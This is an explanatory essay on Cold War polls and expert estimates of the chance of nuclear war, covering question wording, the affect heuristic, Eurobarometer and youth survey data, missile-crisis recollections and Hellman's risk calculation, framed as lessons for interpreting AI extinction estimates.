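# Cold War estimates of the chance of nuclear war, and what they teach about reading AI doom numbers

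## What were people asked, and what makes a forecast affect-laden?

During the Cold War, pollsters regularly asked the public whether it expected a third world war. In the early 1980s, psychologists and strategists put similar questions to students, schoolchildren and specialists. Many of the answers were high, but no nuclear war has followed. Today pollsters and researchers ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction, and a person's answer is often called their p(doom). The nuclear answers are older estimates of this kind, which we can now examine with some four decades of hindsight.

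A figure of this kind can depend heavily on how the question is worded, and to some extent on dread. Psychologists call the good or bad feeling that comes with a thought or image *affect*. An affect-laden forecast is a stated likelihood that depends partly on how the speaker feels about the event.

### The last decade of the Cold War

For much of the 1970s the American and Soviet governments pursued détente, an easing of tension through arms-control treaties and trade, but it broke down at the end of the decade. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20 missiles, and offered Moscow talks about both. Later that month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Americans thought relations with the Soviet Union had worsened since the early 1970s, according to *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*.

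Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in West European cities during the dispute over the new missiles, known as the Euromissile dispute. In the United States, the nuclear freeze movement called on both powers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reported that 77 percent of Americans supported a mutual freeze. Many of them also wanted to get tough and build up the armed forces. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith found this wish alongside growing support for nuclear agreements with the Soviets, which rose from 58 percent in 1975 to 71 percent in 1984.

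Tension peaked in 1983. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence research programme. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. In November NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer, that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack. That same month, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas and Missouri. The first of the new missiles also reached Europe that month, and Soviet negotiators then walked out of the Geneva talks.

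Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

### Five kinds of question

In the oldest kind of question, pollsters ask whether a person expects war. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted about 200 times since 1944 that American pollsters had asked people whether they expected another world war within a stated period, from six months to a lifetime. The share of respondents who say yes is a *war expectation*. Pollsters used the question constantly until the early 1960s and almost dropped it after 1963.

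Other pollsters offered a verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". This lets people express degrees of belief, but one respondent may use "fairly likely" to mean 30 percent and another may use it to mean 70. Fiske, who reviewed more than fifty studies, used similar wording to sum up the average American view that nuclear war within ten years was fairly unlikely.

A few researchers asked for a percentage chance, here called a *stated probability*. When Fiske and her collaborators asked people in Pittsburgh, the average answer was a one-third chance of nuclear war within the respondent's lifetime. Respondents in a Chicago sample put the chance at one half.

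Researchers who studied young people often asked whether they agreed with a statement instead of asking for a number. Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high school seniors that began in 1975, included an item on whether nuclear or biological annihilation was likely. A student could therefore agree with it while thinking of germ warfare.

The same survey asked how often pupils worried about nuclear war. Worry is not a forecast, though the two are easy to confuse in a newspaper summary. Diamond and Bachman separated them in 1986. According to Powell's master's thesis, they used "nuclear concern" for frequent worry and "nuclear despair" for the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity would probably not survive. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports a very low correlation between the two, which surprised the researchers. Pupils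 who worried often were therefore not much more likely to expect annihilation. They tended to be more interested in government and to believe that political action works.

### Shares, averages and years

"Forty percent expect war" and "the average person gives a 40 percent chance of war" mean different things. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 put the chance of war at 60 percent and the other 60 put it at 10 percent. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", then 40 percent of the town expects war, but the average stated probability is only 30 percent (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10). If all 100 people instead put the chance at 40 percent, the average would be 40 percent, but nobody would expect war.

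If 40 percent of respondents "expect" war in that sense, the average probability across all respondents could be almost any figure between 20 and 70 percent. It would be just over 20 percent if those who expect war put the chance barely above even and everyone else said zero, and 70 percent if they were certain and everyone else said exactly 50. In practice the average is even less certain, because some people will say they "expect" a war to which they give one chance in three.

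Some published figures mix the two. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the probability of a world war within ten years was 50 percent or higher. The 52 percent is the share of respondents who gave that answer, not the chance of war. By the same arithmetic, the average stated probability could have been anywhere from 26 percent to just under 76 percent.

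The number of years in the question matters too. Let h be the annual risk, the chance that war breaks out in a given year if it has not broken out before, and suppose for simplicity that h stays the same. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − h. The chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of at least one war in T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

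A small annual risk adds up to an alarming one over a lifetime. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the chance is about 18 percent over ten years (1 − 0.98^10) and about 55 percent over forty. The same arithmetic can convert a forecast for a longer period into an annual risk, and it shows that two answers that look fairly close can imply very different annual risks if they cover different periods. A Pittsburgh resident with forty years left to live who answered "one third" for their lifetime was implying an annual risk of about 1 percent, whereas someone who gave even odds for the next ten years was implying nearly 7 percent.

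In Mueller's statistical analysis of polls from 1947 to 1963, more people expected war when the question covered a longer period, and the length of the period alone accounted for 70 percent of the variation in war expectations. This doesn't establish whether the share expecting war grew at the rate the formula would require.

### How feeling gets into a forecast

The standard account of affect in such judgements comes from Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They proposed that people associate good or bad feelings with their images of objects and events, and consult those feelings as a heuristic, or mental short cut, when making a judgement, because this is quicker than weighing the pros and cons.

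They started from the finding that people who rate a technology as high in risk tend to rate it as low in benefit. This was odd because, they argued, dangerous activities actually tend to be useful, since society would ban anything both dangerous and useless. A single feeling behind both ratings would explain the pattern. Someone who dislikes pesticides, for example, would rate them as more risky and less beneficial. But a person might also reason their way to an overall judgment of a technology and base both ratings on that.

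To tell these apart, Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian psychology students rate 23 items, including bicycles and nuclear power plants, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per rating. Time pressure leaves less room for reasoning, so it should strengthen the negative link between judged risk and benefit if that link comes from feeling. The link was modestly stronger under time pressure, with an average correlation within one student's ratings of −0.45, against −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The contrast was clearer when they compared students' ratings of each item separately. Under time pressure, 13 of the 23 items showed a significant negative link, against two without it. In a second experiment, they gave people new information to change how favourably they felt about an item, and their judgements of risk and benefit shifted accordingly.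 Efendic (2021) replicated the negative link across three technologies in two well-powered studies, with one exception that the theory does not predict, which was that stressing a technology's lack of benefits did not change its judged risk.

The feeling that influences a forecast need not come from the event being forecast. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read sad news stories and found that they then gave higher estimates of risks, even risks unrelated to the stories. *Replicating the relationship between emotions and judgments of risk* (2022) places this among the early experiments that treated emotion simply as pleasant or unpleasant and found that a bad mood made people more pessimistic. If the effect applies to forecasts of war, a respondent who had just watched grim news about something else might have given a higher estimate.

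Later psychologists, notably Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, argued that the specific emotion matters, so fear and anger can have different effects even though both are unpleasant. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Associations of fear anger happiness and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans. They confirmed the link between emotion and optimism about risk overall and for positive events, but not for negative events, the category that includes nuclear war.

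This research does not directly test nuclear forecasts. Finucane's students rated how "risky" an item was on a seven-point scale, and a high rating can mean that an accident is likely or that it would be dreadful. A percentage chance is supposed to measure only likelihood. The more recent *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* applies the affect heuristic to survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, but the respondents chose whether to launch a nuclear strike in an imagined war with Iran and were not asked how likely such a war was.

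A second theory, risk-as-feelings, concerns cases where people's dread of a risk differs from their judgement of it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) distinguished the emotions people expect to have later, such as regret, from the fear or dread they feel now when they think about the risk. Present dread responds to things that have little to do with probability, such as how vivid or how close in time the danger is. So people can be terrified of a plane crash they know is very unlikely, yet drive to the airport without fear. Loewenstein and colleagues held that when feeling and judgement differ, feeling often drives behaviour. They also allowed that judgement can arouse feelings and feelings can influence judgement.

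The two theories are compatible, but they suggest different patterns to look for in the polls. If people use their dread as a cue to likelihood, the most worried should give the highest estimates. If dread and judgement are separate, a person can think war likely without worrying about it. Fiske describes survivalists who fit the second pattern almost exactly. They built shelters, stored food and rated nuclear war as relatively probable, but did not report being worried about it, apparently because they thought they would survive. Ordinary Americans showed a milder form of the same pattern. Their answers implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried.

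A forecast shaped by feeling can still be good. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients whose brain damage blocks bodily emotional reactions but leaves their reasoning mostly intact. These patients make markedly worse decisions about risk. Calling a nuclear estimate affect-laden describes where it came from, so its accuracy needs to be checked separately.

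### Four readings of a high answer

At least four things could have produced the high figures of the 1980s, and more than one may have influenced the same respondent.

One possibility is that people were reporting how frightened they were. If so, anything that frightened them should have raised their estimates, even when nothing had changed between Washington and Moscow. The film *The Day After* came close to a natural test of this. Fiske reviewed the many studies of its effects and found that it made people think about nuclear war far more and left some of them more worried, but did not change their estimates of its likelihood. This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, but the estimates could still have reflected a dread built up over years, which a single film could hardly add to.

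Mueller preferred to treat the answers as a measure of how much political danger people perceived. If that is what they measured, the figures should rise in a crisis and fall when the powers come to terms. War expectations did rise with the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Berlin crisis of 1961. But crises are frightening as well as dangerous, so those rises could reflect either dread or perceived danger. Distinguishing the two would require a period in which the danger changed and the dread did not, or the reverse.

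Some people may also have named a high figure to show how much they cared or which side they were on, which survey researchers call expressive reporting. If so, the highest numbers should come from people with a cause to promote, and should have little bearing on how they planned their own lives. Beard observes that some probability claims about global catastrophes serve to raise awareness or help different groups coordinate, purposes that need less accuracy than, say, insurance does. But Beard is discussing the estimates that researchers use, and a voter on the telephone has no audience but the interviewer. Fiske's review offers only weak support for expressive reporting. Beliefs about nuclear war varied little with political ideology. Some studies did find higher estimates among antinuclear activists, but they may have become activists because they sincerely thought war was likely.

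Finally, the wording of the question may have shaped the answers, since the figures jumped when the wording changed but the world had not. In the mid-1940s the Roper poll asked whether there would probably be another big war within 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war over that whole period than expected it within ten years when pollsters asked in the usual way. These results are inconsistent, because a war within ten years is also a war within 25. A split poll in 1976 is weaker evidence. It found that 57 percent expected the United States to fight in a "war" within ten years and 43 percent in a "world war", but after Korea and Vietnam respondents were right to treat those as different events.

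Mueller concluded that one could not say in any precise sense how many Americans "actually believed" that world war was imminent, since an equally sensible question would have yielded a very different number. But he thought that as long as pollsters kept the wording fixed, any bias it had stayed the same, so a rise or fall in the share who expected war still reflected some change in what people thought.

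## How likely did adults and students think nuclear war was?

In most American surveys of the early 1980s, between a third and two-thirds of respondents expected a nuclear war or thought one likely. Adults usually answered about the next ten years and students about their lifetimes, so a higher figure for students does not by itself mean they were more pessimistic. On average, Western Europeans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 42 percent in 1980 and 23 percent in 1987.

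### American adults

In April 1982, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup that the United States was likely to become involved in a nuclear war within ten years, and 45 percent thought it unlikely, according to Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* (Gallup, 1998). In a recent YouGov poll, a similar share, 46 percent, thought it likely.

Gallup also used a four-step scale in 1983. About a quarter of Americans thought nuclear war within ten years was very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. Fiske, who reports these figures, combines those who thought it very likely with those who had no opinion, and together they make up the remaining quarter. If about 7 percent had no opinion, as in April 1982, about 18 percent thought war very likely, bringing the total who thought it likely to about 43 percent. Fiske's summary that the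 average American thought nuclear war fairly unlikely reasonably describes the middle of the distribution, but a large minority thought it likely.

The 52 percent of Americans who gave a world war at least even odds at the end of 1983 seems larger than this share, but it includes everyone who said exactly 50. In Western Europe that autumn, 15 percent of respondents chose exactly 50 on a similar question. If Americans did so equally often, only about 37 percent thought a world war more likely than not. Both calculations are rough, but they suggest that about two in five American adults thought war within a decade was more likely than not.

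Most Americans assumed that a world war would be nuclear, though it need not be. Fiske cites polls since 1946 in which 63 to 79 percent of respondents believed that any later major war would be nuclear.

Americans became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war between the 1950s and 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the armed forces would protect the country completely from an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage. About 40 percent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70 percent did by 1983. So a respondent who called nuclear war "fairly likely" in 1983 usually expected such a war to kill them.

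Few American researchers asked adults for a percentage. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one-third in a Pittsburgh sample and one-half in a Chicago sample. The gap of about 17 percentage points is a reason not to treat either local average as the national figure. In a 1954 survey, the average American put the chance of another world war at about 50/50. Fiske concludes that people had become somewhat less pessimistic by the 1980s, but the comparison is between a national survey about world war and local surveys about nuclear war.

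Other pollsters asked Americans to name the country's main problem. This measures salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, which can change for reasons unrelated to the chance of war. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported that 26 percent of 1,017 adults named nuclear war as the nation's chief concern in January 1985, up from 17 percent earlier in a series that began in 1982. Over the same series, the share who named unemployment fell from 46 to 24 percent. John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who presented the results, thought the two changes were connected because people worry more about nuclear war when their basic needs are met. If he was right, some of the increase came from the economic recovery. Each person could also name only one top problem, so as fewer people named unemployment, more had to name something else.

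### Western Europe

The Eurobarometer, the European Community's regular opinion survey, provides a yearly series of stated probabilities. Interviewers visited people aged 15 and over at home and asked them to assess the chances of a world war breaking out in the next ten years. They showed people a card with a scale in steps of ten, from 100 for a certain world war to 0 for no danger of war. Each survey covered roughly 10,000 to 12,000 people. The Commission of the European Communities' *Eurobarometer Public Opinion in the European Community* (1988) gives the answers for each autumn, as percentages of those who replied.

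| Year | Average answer | Above 50 | Exactly 50 | 10 to 40 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 42 | 34% | 15% | 34% | 17% |
| 1981 | 35 | 24% | 16% | 38% | 22% |
| 1982 | 30 | 17% | 15% | 39% | 28% |
| 1983 | 32 | 17% | 15% | 42% | 25% |
| 1984 | 25 | 13% | 13% | 39% | 35% |
| 1985 | 23 | 11% | 11% | 41% | 37% |
| 1986 | 24 | 12% | 11% | 44% | 34% |
| 1987 | 23 | 12% | 10% | 45% | 34% |

The answers were highest in 1980. The French defence specialist Pierre Lellouche recalls that leaders including the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and Pope John Paul II warned of another world war as the decade began, and that polls in several countries that year showed similar fears. By 1982, the average had fallen by twelve points. It rose slightly in October 1983, a month after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner and a month before the first new American missiles arrived. Somewhat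 fewer people said there was no danger that autumn, but the share who gave 50 or more did not rise.

The Community's growth from nine countries to twelve during these years can hardly explain the fall. Most of the fall came before Spain and Portugal were added to the figures in 1985, and in 1987 the averages in Greece, Spain and Portugal were within two points of the Community average. National averages that year ranged from 20 in Denmark to 30 in Belgium, with West Germany at 22 and the United Kingdom at 23.

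The Commission of the European Communities gave these answers labels that make them sound calmer than they were. It counted everyone who answered between 10 and 40 as seeing "little danger", and its chart of growing confidence in world peace combines them with the people who answered zero. By that definition, two-thirds of Western Europeans saw little or no danger in 1983, including some who put the chance of a world war by 1993 at 40 percent.

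Even so, Western Europeans gave lower answers than Americans. In the autumn of 1983, 32 percent of them put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more, compared with 52 percent of Americans at the end of the year. Events between the two surveys, including the broadcast of *The Day After* and the end of the Geneva missile talks, may explain part of the gap. But the film did not change estimates of likelihood in the studies Fiske reviewed, and the other events of those two months seem unlikely to explain all of a twenty-point difference.

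### Students and teenagers

The best evidence on students comes from Monitoring the Future, the annual survey of American high school seniors. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, singled it out for its rigorous sampling. The survey's researchers chose about 130 public and private schools in 48 states by a three-stage random procedure. Each spring, 77 to 85 percent of students in the selected classes took part, which gave samples of 16,662 to 18,924 seniors a year from 1976 to 1982.

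The seniors read a statement that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime. The share who agreed or mostly agreed rose from 23.1 percent in 1976 to 35.3 percent in 1982 among boys, and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. The wording stayed the same, so the rise probably reflects a real change in their views.

The level of agreement is harder to interpret. The statement describes the end of humanity, so a senior who expected a nuclear war with many survivors had reason to disagree. But agreement could also overstate how many expected nuclear war, because the statement includes biological annihilation and some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Many seniors also seem to have had no firm view. In 1982 slightly more than 15 percent disagreed with the statement, so about half must have chosen an answer in between.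 That same year a majority agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

The same seniors said how often they worried about the chance of nuclear war, among other national problems. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about it rose from 7.2 to 31.2 percent, and the share who never worried fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Frequent worry among boys more than quadrupled, while the expectation of annihilation rose by about half. Anyone who inferred forecasts from worry would have greatly overestimated how much the forecasts had changed.

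Some of this may have been part of a wider pessimism. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, which covers the classes of 1975 to 1984, reports that recent seniors had also grown more worried about whether they would marry, have children and be materially comfortable, and put more emphasis on job security. Most young people did not expect world conditions to improve in the next few years.

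Smaller surveys included more direct questions about war. In 1981, 182 Harvard undergraduates answered the question "Do you think there will be a nuclear war in your lifetime?" Thirty-nine percent said yes and 61 percent no, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll*. Fifty-seven percent of the students were more concerned about nuclear war than they had been a year earlier. In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 students aged 11 to 19 in the San Jose and Los Angeles areas. More than half thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war in their lifetimes.

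The highest American figure comes from Gallup, which surveyed a national cross-section of 514 teenagers aged 13 to 18 between April and June 1984. Fifty-one percent thought it somewhat likely that someone would start a nuclear war in their lifetimes, and another 15 percent thought it very likely. Nearly half said the possibility had some influence on their plans for the future.

In 1983, 52 percent of a representative sample of British 15- to 18-year-olds thought nuclear war was quite or extremely likely in their lifetimes. West German polls from the start of the 1980s found that about half of people aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world. In the Dutch city of Groningen, most of the 13- and 14-year-olds in a 1981 survey believed that a nuclear war would come and destroy their city. By contrast, only 26 percent of 917 Swedes aged 13 to 15 thought that nuclear war would definitely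 or probably occur in their lifetimes.

| Who answered | When | Event and period | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | April 1982 | US involvement in nuclear war, 10 years | 48% likely, 45% unlikely | Moore |
| American adults | 1983 | Nuclear war, 10 years | About a quarter each "very unlikely", "fairly unlikely" and "fairly likely" | Fiske |
| American adults | End of 1983 | World war, 10 years | 52% gave a chance of 50% or more | *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* |
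| Pittsburgh adults | Published 1983 | Nuclear war, lifetime | Average of one-third | Fiske |
| Chicago adults | Published 1983 | Nuclear war, lifetime | Average of one-half | Fiske |
| European Community, aged 15 and over | Autumn 1983 | World war, 10 years | Average of 32%; 32% gave 50% or more | Commission of the European Communities |
| American high school seniors | Spring 1982 | Nuclear or biological annihilation, lifetime | 35.3% of boys and 36.0% of girls agreed | Beardslee |
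| Harvard undergraduates | 1981 | Nuclear war, lifetime | 39% yes | The Harvard Crimson |
| Californians aged 11 to 19 | May 1983 | US-Soviet nuclear war, lifetime | More than half expected it | Beardslee |
| Americans aged 13 to 18 | April to June 1984 | Nuclear war, lifetime | 51% somewhat likely, 15% very likely | Beardslee |
| Britons aged 15 to 18 | 1983 | Nuclear war, lifetime | 52% quite or extremely likely | Beardslee |
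| West Germans aged 18 to 24 | By 1982 | Destruction of the world by nuclear war | About 50% expected it | Beardslee |
| Swedes aged 13 to 15 | Early or mid-1980s | Nuclear war, lifetime | 26% definitely or probably | Beardslee |

### How soon did they expect it?

Teenagers have more years left than adults, so a teenager who sees the same annual risk should give a higher chance of war in their lifetime. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of war is about 26 percent over the next 30 years and about 42 percent over the next 55. This alone could explain some of the difference between the Gallup teenagers' answers and the Pittsburgh adults'.

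Of the Harvard students who answered yes, 21 percent expected the war within five years, 27 percent in five to ten years and 42 percent in ten to 25 years. So about 19 percent of all the students expected a nuclear war within ten years (0.39 × 0.48), far below the 48 percent of American adults who told Gallup a few months later that one was likely in the same period. The exact figure is unreliable, since 19 percent of this sample is only about 34 people. But the answers do show that a group can sound alarmed about nuclear war in its lifetime while being fairly calm about the next ten years.

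The Monitoring the Future surveys gave similar results. The analysis of the yearly answers in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* indicated that young people tended to fall back on the view that the threat was not imminent, rather than become fatalistic about nuclear war. The paper recommended that anyone who wanted to change public attitudes should argue that war might come soon, because further descriptions of the devastation would probably have less influence.

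The adult figures are harder to reconcile. In 1983, Western Europeans put the chance at 32 percent over ten years, on average. If that risk had continued unchanged, the chance over forty years would be about 79 percent (1 − 0.68^4). Yet adults in Pittsburgh put the chance over a lifetime at one-third, and adults in Chicago put it at one-half. Greater optimism among Americans can't explain the gap, because they were more pessimistic than Western Europeans on the ten-year question. Part of the mismatch may arise because one question was about a world war and the other about a nuclear war, but respondents may also have paid too little attention to the number of years.

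### Problems with the youth studies

In one of the first of the new studies of young people, Beardslee and his fellow psychiatrist John Mack surveyed 1,143 students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. They did not draw a systematic sample, and their questionnaire dealt only with nuclear matters. They asked students when they had first become aware of the nuclear threat and how it had affected them. Both questions presuppose that the student feels threatened. Beardslee later conceded that the students knew what the researchers were interested in and that this may have affected their answers. He also pointed out that such a questionnaire cannot show how nuclear war ranks among a teenager's concerns.

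A New Zealand questionnaire had the same fault. It asked 876 secondary school students only about nuclear issues, and half of them thought the situation would deteriorate "through more armaments or world war". That half would include any students who expected a larger arms race but no war.

In interviews about nuclear weapons, all 31 Boston-area teenagers said the weapons affected their lives every day. In the 1982 national survey, fewer than a third of senior boys said they often worried about nuclear war. The questions differed, and 31 people are too few to represent even Boston, but interviews devoted to the subject very likely brought out concern that teenagers seldom have on their minds.

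Goldenring and Doctor designed their Californian questionnaire to deal with this problem. They listed nuclear war as one of 20 worries, and teenage students rated each on a four-step scale from "not worried" to "very worried". Nuclear war came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades, and 58 percent rated themselves in the upper part of the scale. When the students picked their top five worries, nuclear war came second, behind a parent's death. Nuclear war was still one of several serious worries when it was listed among others, which suggests that the earlier results did not come entirely from asking only about nuclear war.

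However, a list still reminds people of things they might not have mentioned. In Chicago, Daniel Offer and his colleagues interviewed 356 high school juniors in 1983 and 1984 as part of a general study of adolescence, and asked what problems faced the world. Only about a fifth mentioned nuclear issues, including nuclear energy. In Toronto, researchers used both methods with the same group of more than a thousand students in 1984. When the students named their three greatest worries in their own words, 51 percent mentioned war and peace. When they rated nine worries from a list, 63 percent said nuclear war was very important to them. The results suggest that the list led more students to report a concern that was already common, though the comparison is inexact because "war and peace" is a broader category and rating is easier than recalling.

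The strongest evidence that the questionnaires did not create the concern comes from Finland. Researchers there mailed a survey of health habits to a national sample of 12- to 18-year-olds, and 6,851, or 81 percent, replied. The 108 questions mostly covered subjects such as family, school, exercise and symptoms. When asked to write down their three main fears, 81 percent of the respondents listed war. They did not necessarily mean nuclear war, and listing it as a fear did not mean they thought it was likely.

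Embedding nuclear war in a list of other worries tested how much students worried about it, but did little to test their forecasts. Goldenring and Doctor asked about nuclear war directly in a separate section later in the questionnaire, so students could see what the subject was when they gave their forecasts. Swedish researchers adapted the same questionnaire and found that nuclear war was teenagers' greatest worry, ahead of a parent's death, yet only about a quarter expected it. The Californian students ranked it third, but more than half expected it. A similar questionnaire in two Soviet youth camps in 1983 found that the prospect of nuclear war disturbed nearly 90 percent of 293 children, but they were more optimistic than American children that it would not happen in their lifetimes. The Soviet children were hardly typical, since one camp was for children with outstanding records and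 almost all the children had taken part in official peace education. Still, the Swedish and Soviet results both make it risky to infer whether people expect a nuclear war from how they rank their fears.

Students in the same school share teachers, lessons and local news, so 913 answers from a few Californian school systems contain less independent information than 913 answers from across the country. Schools that agree to a survey about nuclear war may also be those where teachers have already raised the subject. Goldenring and Doctor replicated their findings with 250 suburban students, but these students also lived in southern California, and Beardslee thought the work needed to be repeated elsewhere.

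The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed young people over several sessions, suggested that some might be faking their concern, which would be a form of expressive reporting. Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how he chose his subjects or how many he had interviewed, which makes the suggestion difficult to assess. Fiske warned that researchers might unintentionally exaggerate the distress of ordinary people, because people tend to assume that others share their attitudes (the false consensus effect) and most researchers who studied nuclear fear were themselves worried about nuclear war.

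These criticisms weaken the reports of widespread distress more than they weaken the forecasts. The share of teenagers in Gallup's national sample who called nuclear war likely was higher than the share of Californians who expected it, and the result from the representative British sample nearly matched the Californian one. If local sampling had produced the high forecasts, the national figures should have been clearly lower.

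## What did experts estimate, and on what grounds?

Specialists seldom published a number for the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett reviewed seven decades of literature for *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) and found only nine studies that modelled or quantified the probability. Four date from the 1980s, and one of those was a survey of the public. Strategists mostly argued about the risk without giving numbers. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that deterrence, the threat of retaliation, made the probability close to zero, and his colleague Scott Sagan answered that accidents and false alarms could still start a war. The numbers people quote today come mainly from officials looking back on the Cuban missile crisis and from analysts writing after the Cold War.

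In an older, famous warning, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years unless governments agreed to restrict them. He offered no calculation, only the argument that if enough countries have enough bombs, an accident or an act of madness will eventually set one off. His forecast covered accidents as well as war. It is hard to say whether governments met his condition. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, but their arsenals kept growing and China became a nuclear power a year later.

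### Two recollections of the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from the island. President Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been at most about one in 100. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras calls these arguably the most compelling individual estimates, because both men managed the crisis. Yet Kennedy's figure is 33 to 50 times Bundy's.

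Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differ partly because Kennedy spoke of war and Bundy of nuclear war. But that would explain the whole gap only if just 2 or 3 percent of such wars turned nuclear. Scouras thinks escalation would have been highly likely if the Soviets had started a conventional war, so the difference in definition cannot explain most of the gap.

Kennedy was also describing how things had looked to him during the crisis, when fear could have raised his estimate, while Bundy had seen 26 more years pass without a nuclear war, which could have lowered his. Other participants disagreed just as widely. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered leaving the White House one evening afraid that he would not live to see another Saturday night. Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, said in 1987 that he and others hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange.

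Kennedy and Bundy did not know in 1962 that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. It isn't clear that the torpedoes support Kennedy's higher figure. Scouras points out that both men could have allowed for dangers of this kind without knowing the details, so learning of the torpedoes might not have changed either estimate.

### Hellman's chain of events

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, tried to replace such overall impressions with a calculation. His *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers apply to nuclear power plants. They break a disaster that has never happened into a chain of smaller events, some of which have happened, then estimate the chance of each event and multiply those chances together.

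Hellman's later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the idea with the supersonic airliner Concorde. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so its record looked perfect. That month, a tyre burst and a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, starting a fire that brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who looked at these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

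Hellman considered only nuclear wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) works through the numbers in plain English.

He first counted events that could have set off a Cuban crisis, and found three in the 50 years from 1960. The United States put missiles in Turkey in 1961, President Reagan threatened a naval blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and the United States later planned a missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6 percent a year.

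Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so he put the chance that such an event becomes a crisis at one-third. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of such an event gives a 2 percent chance each year of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or about one every 50 years.

History offers no count for the next step, from a crisis to the use of a nuclear weapon. Hellman relied on the recollections of Kennedy and his advisers, which he took to support anything from 1 to 50 percent. He used 10 to 50 percent:

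0.06 × 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent a year

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1 percent a year

The last step is the chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war. In an appeal based on the paper, Hellman equates the final risk with living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001 percent chance of catastrophic failure per year. That is a total risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which matches the calculation above if the chance of escalation is also between 10 and 50 percent.

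The first two steps of the calculation only restate that one Cuban crisis happened in 50 years. The number of initiating events cancels out, because 3/50 × 1/3 is 1/50, so Hellman would have got the same 2 percent if he had found six such events instead of three. He later merged the two steps into a single estimate because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

With only one crisis in 50 years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annual rate runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent. Hellman used 2 percent but allowed that one could argue for 1 or 4 percent. The table combines those three rates with three estimates of how dangerous a crisis is: Bundy's 1 percent, Hellman's lower figure of 10 percent, and 50 percent, the top of Kennedy's range.

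| Chance of a crisis each year | Annual risk if 1% of crises turn nuclear | If 10% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |

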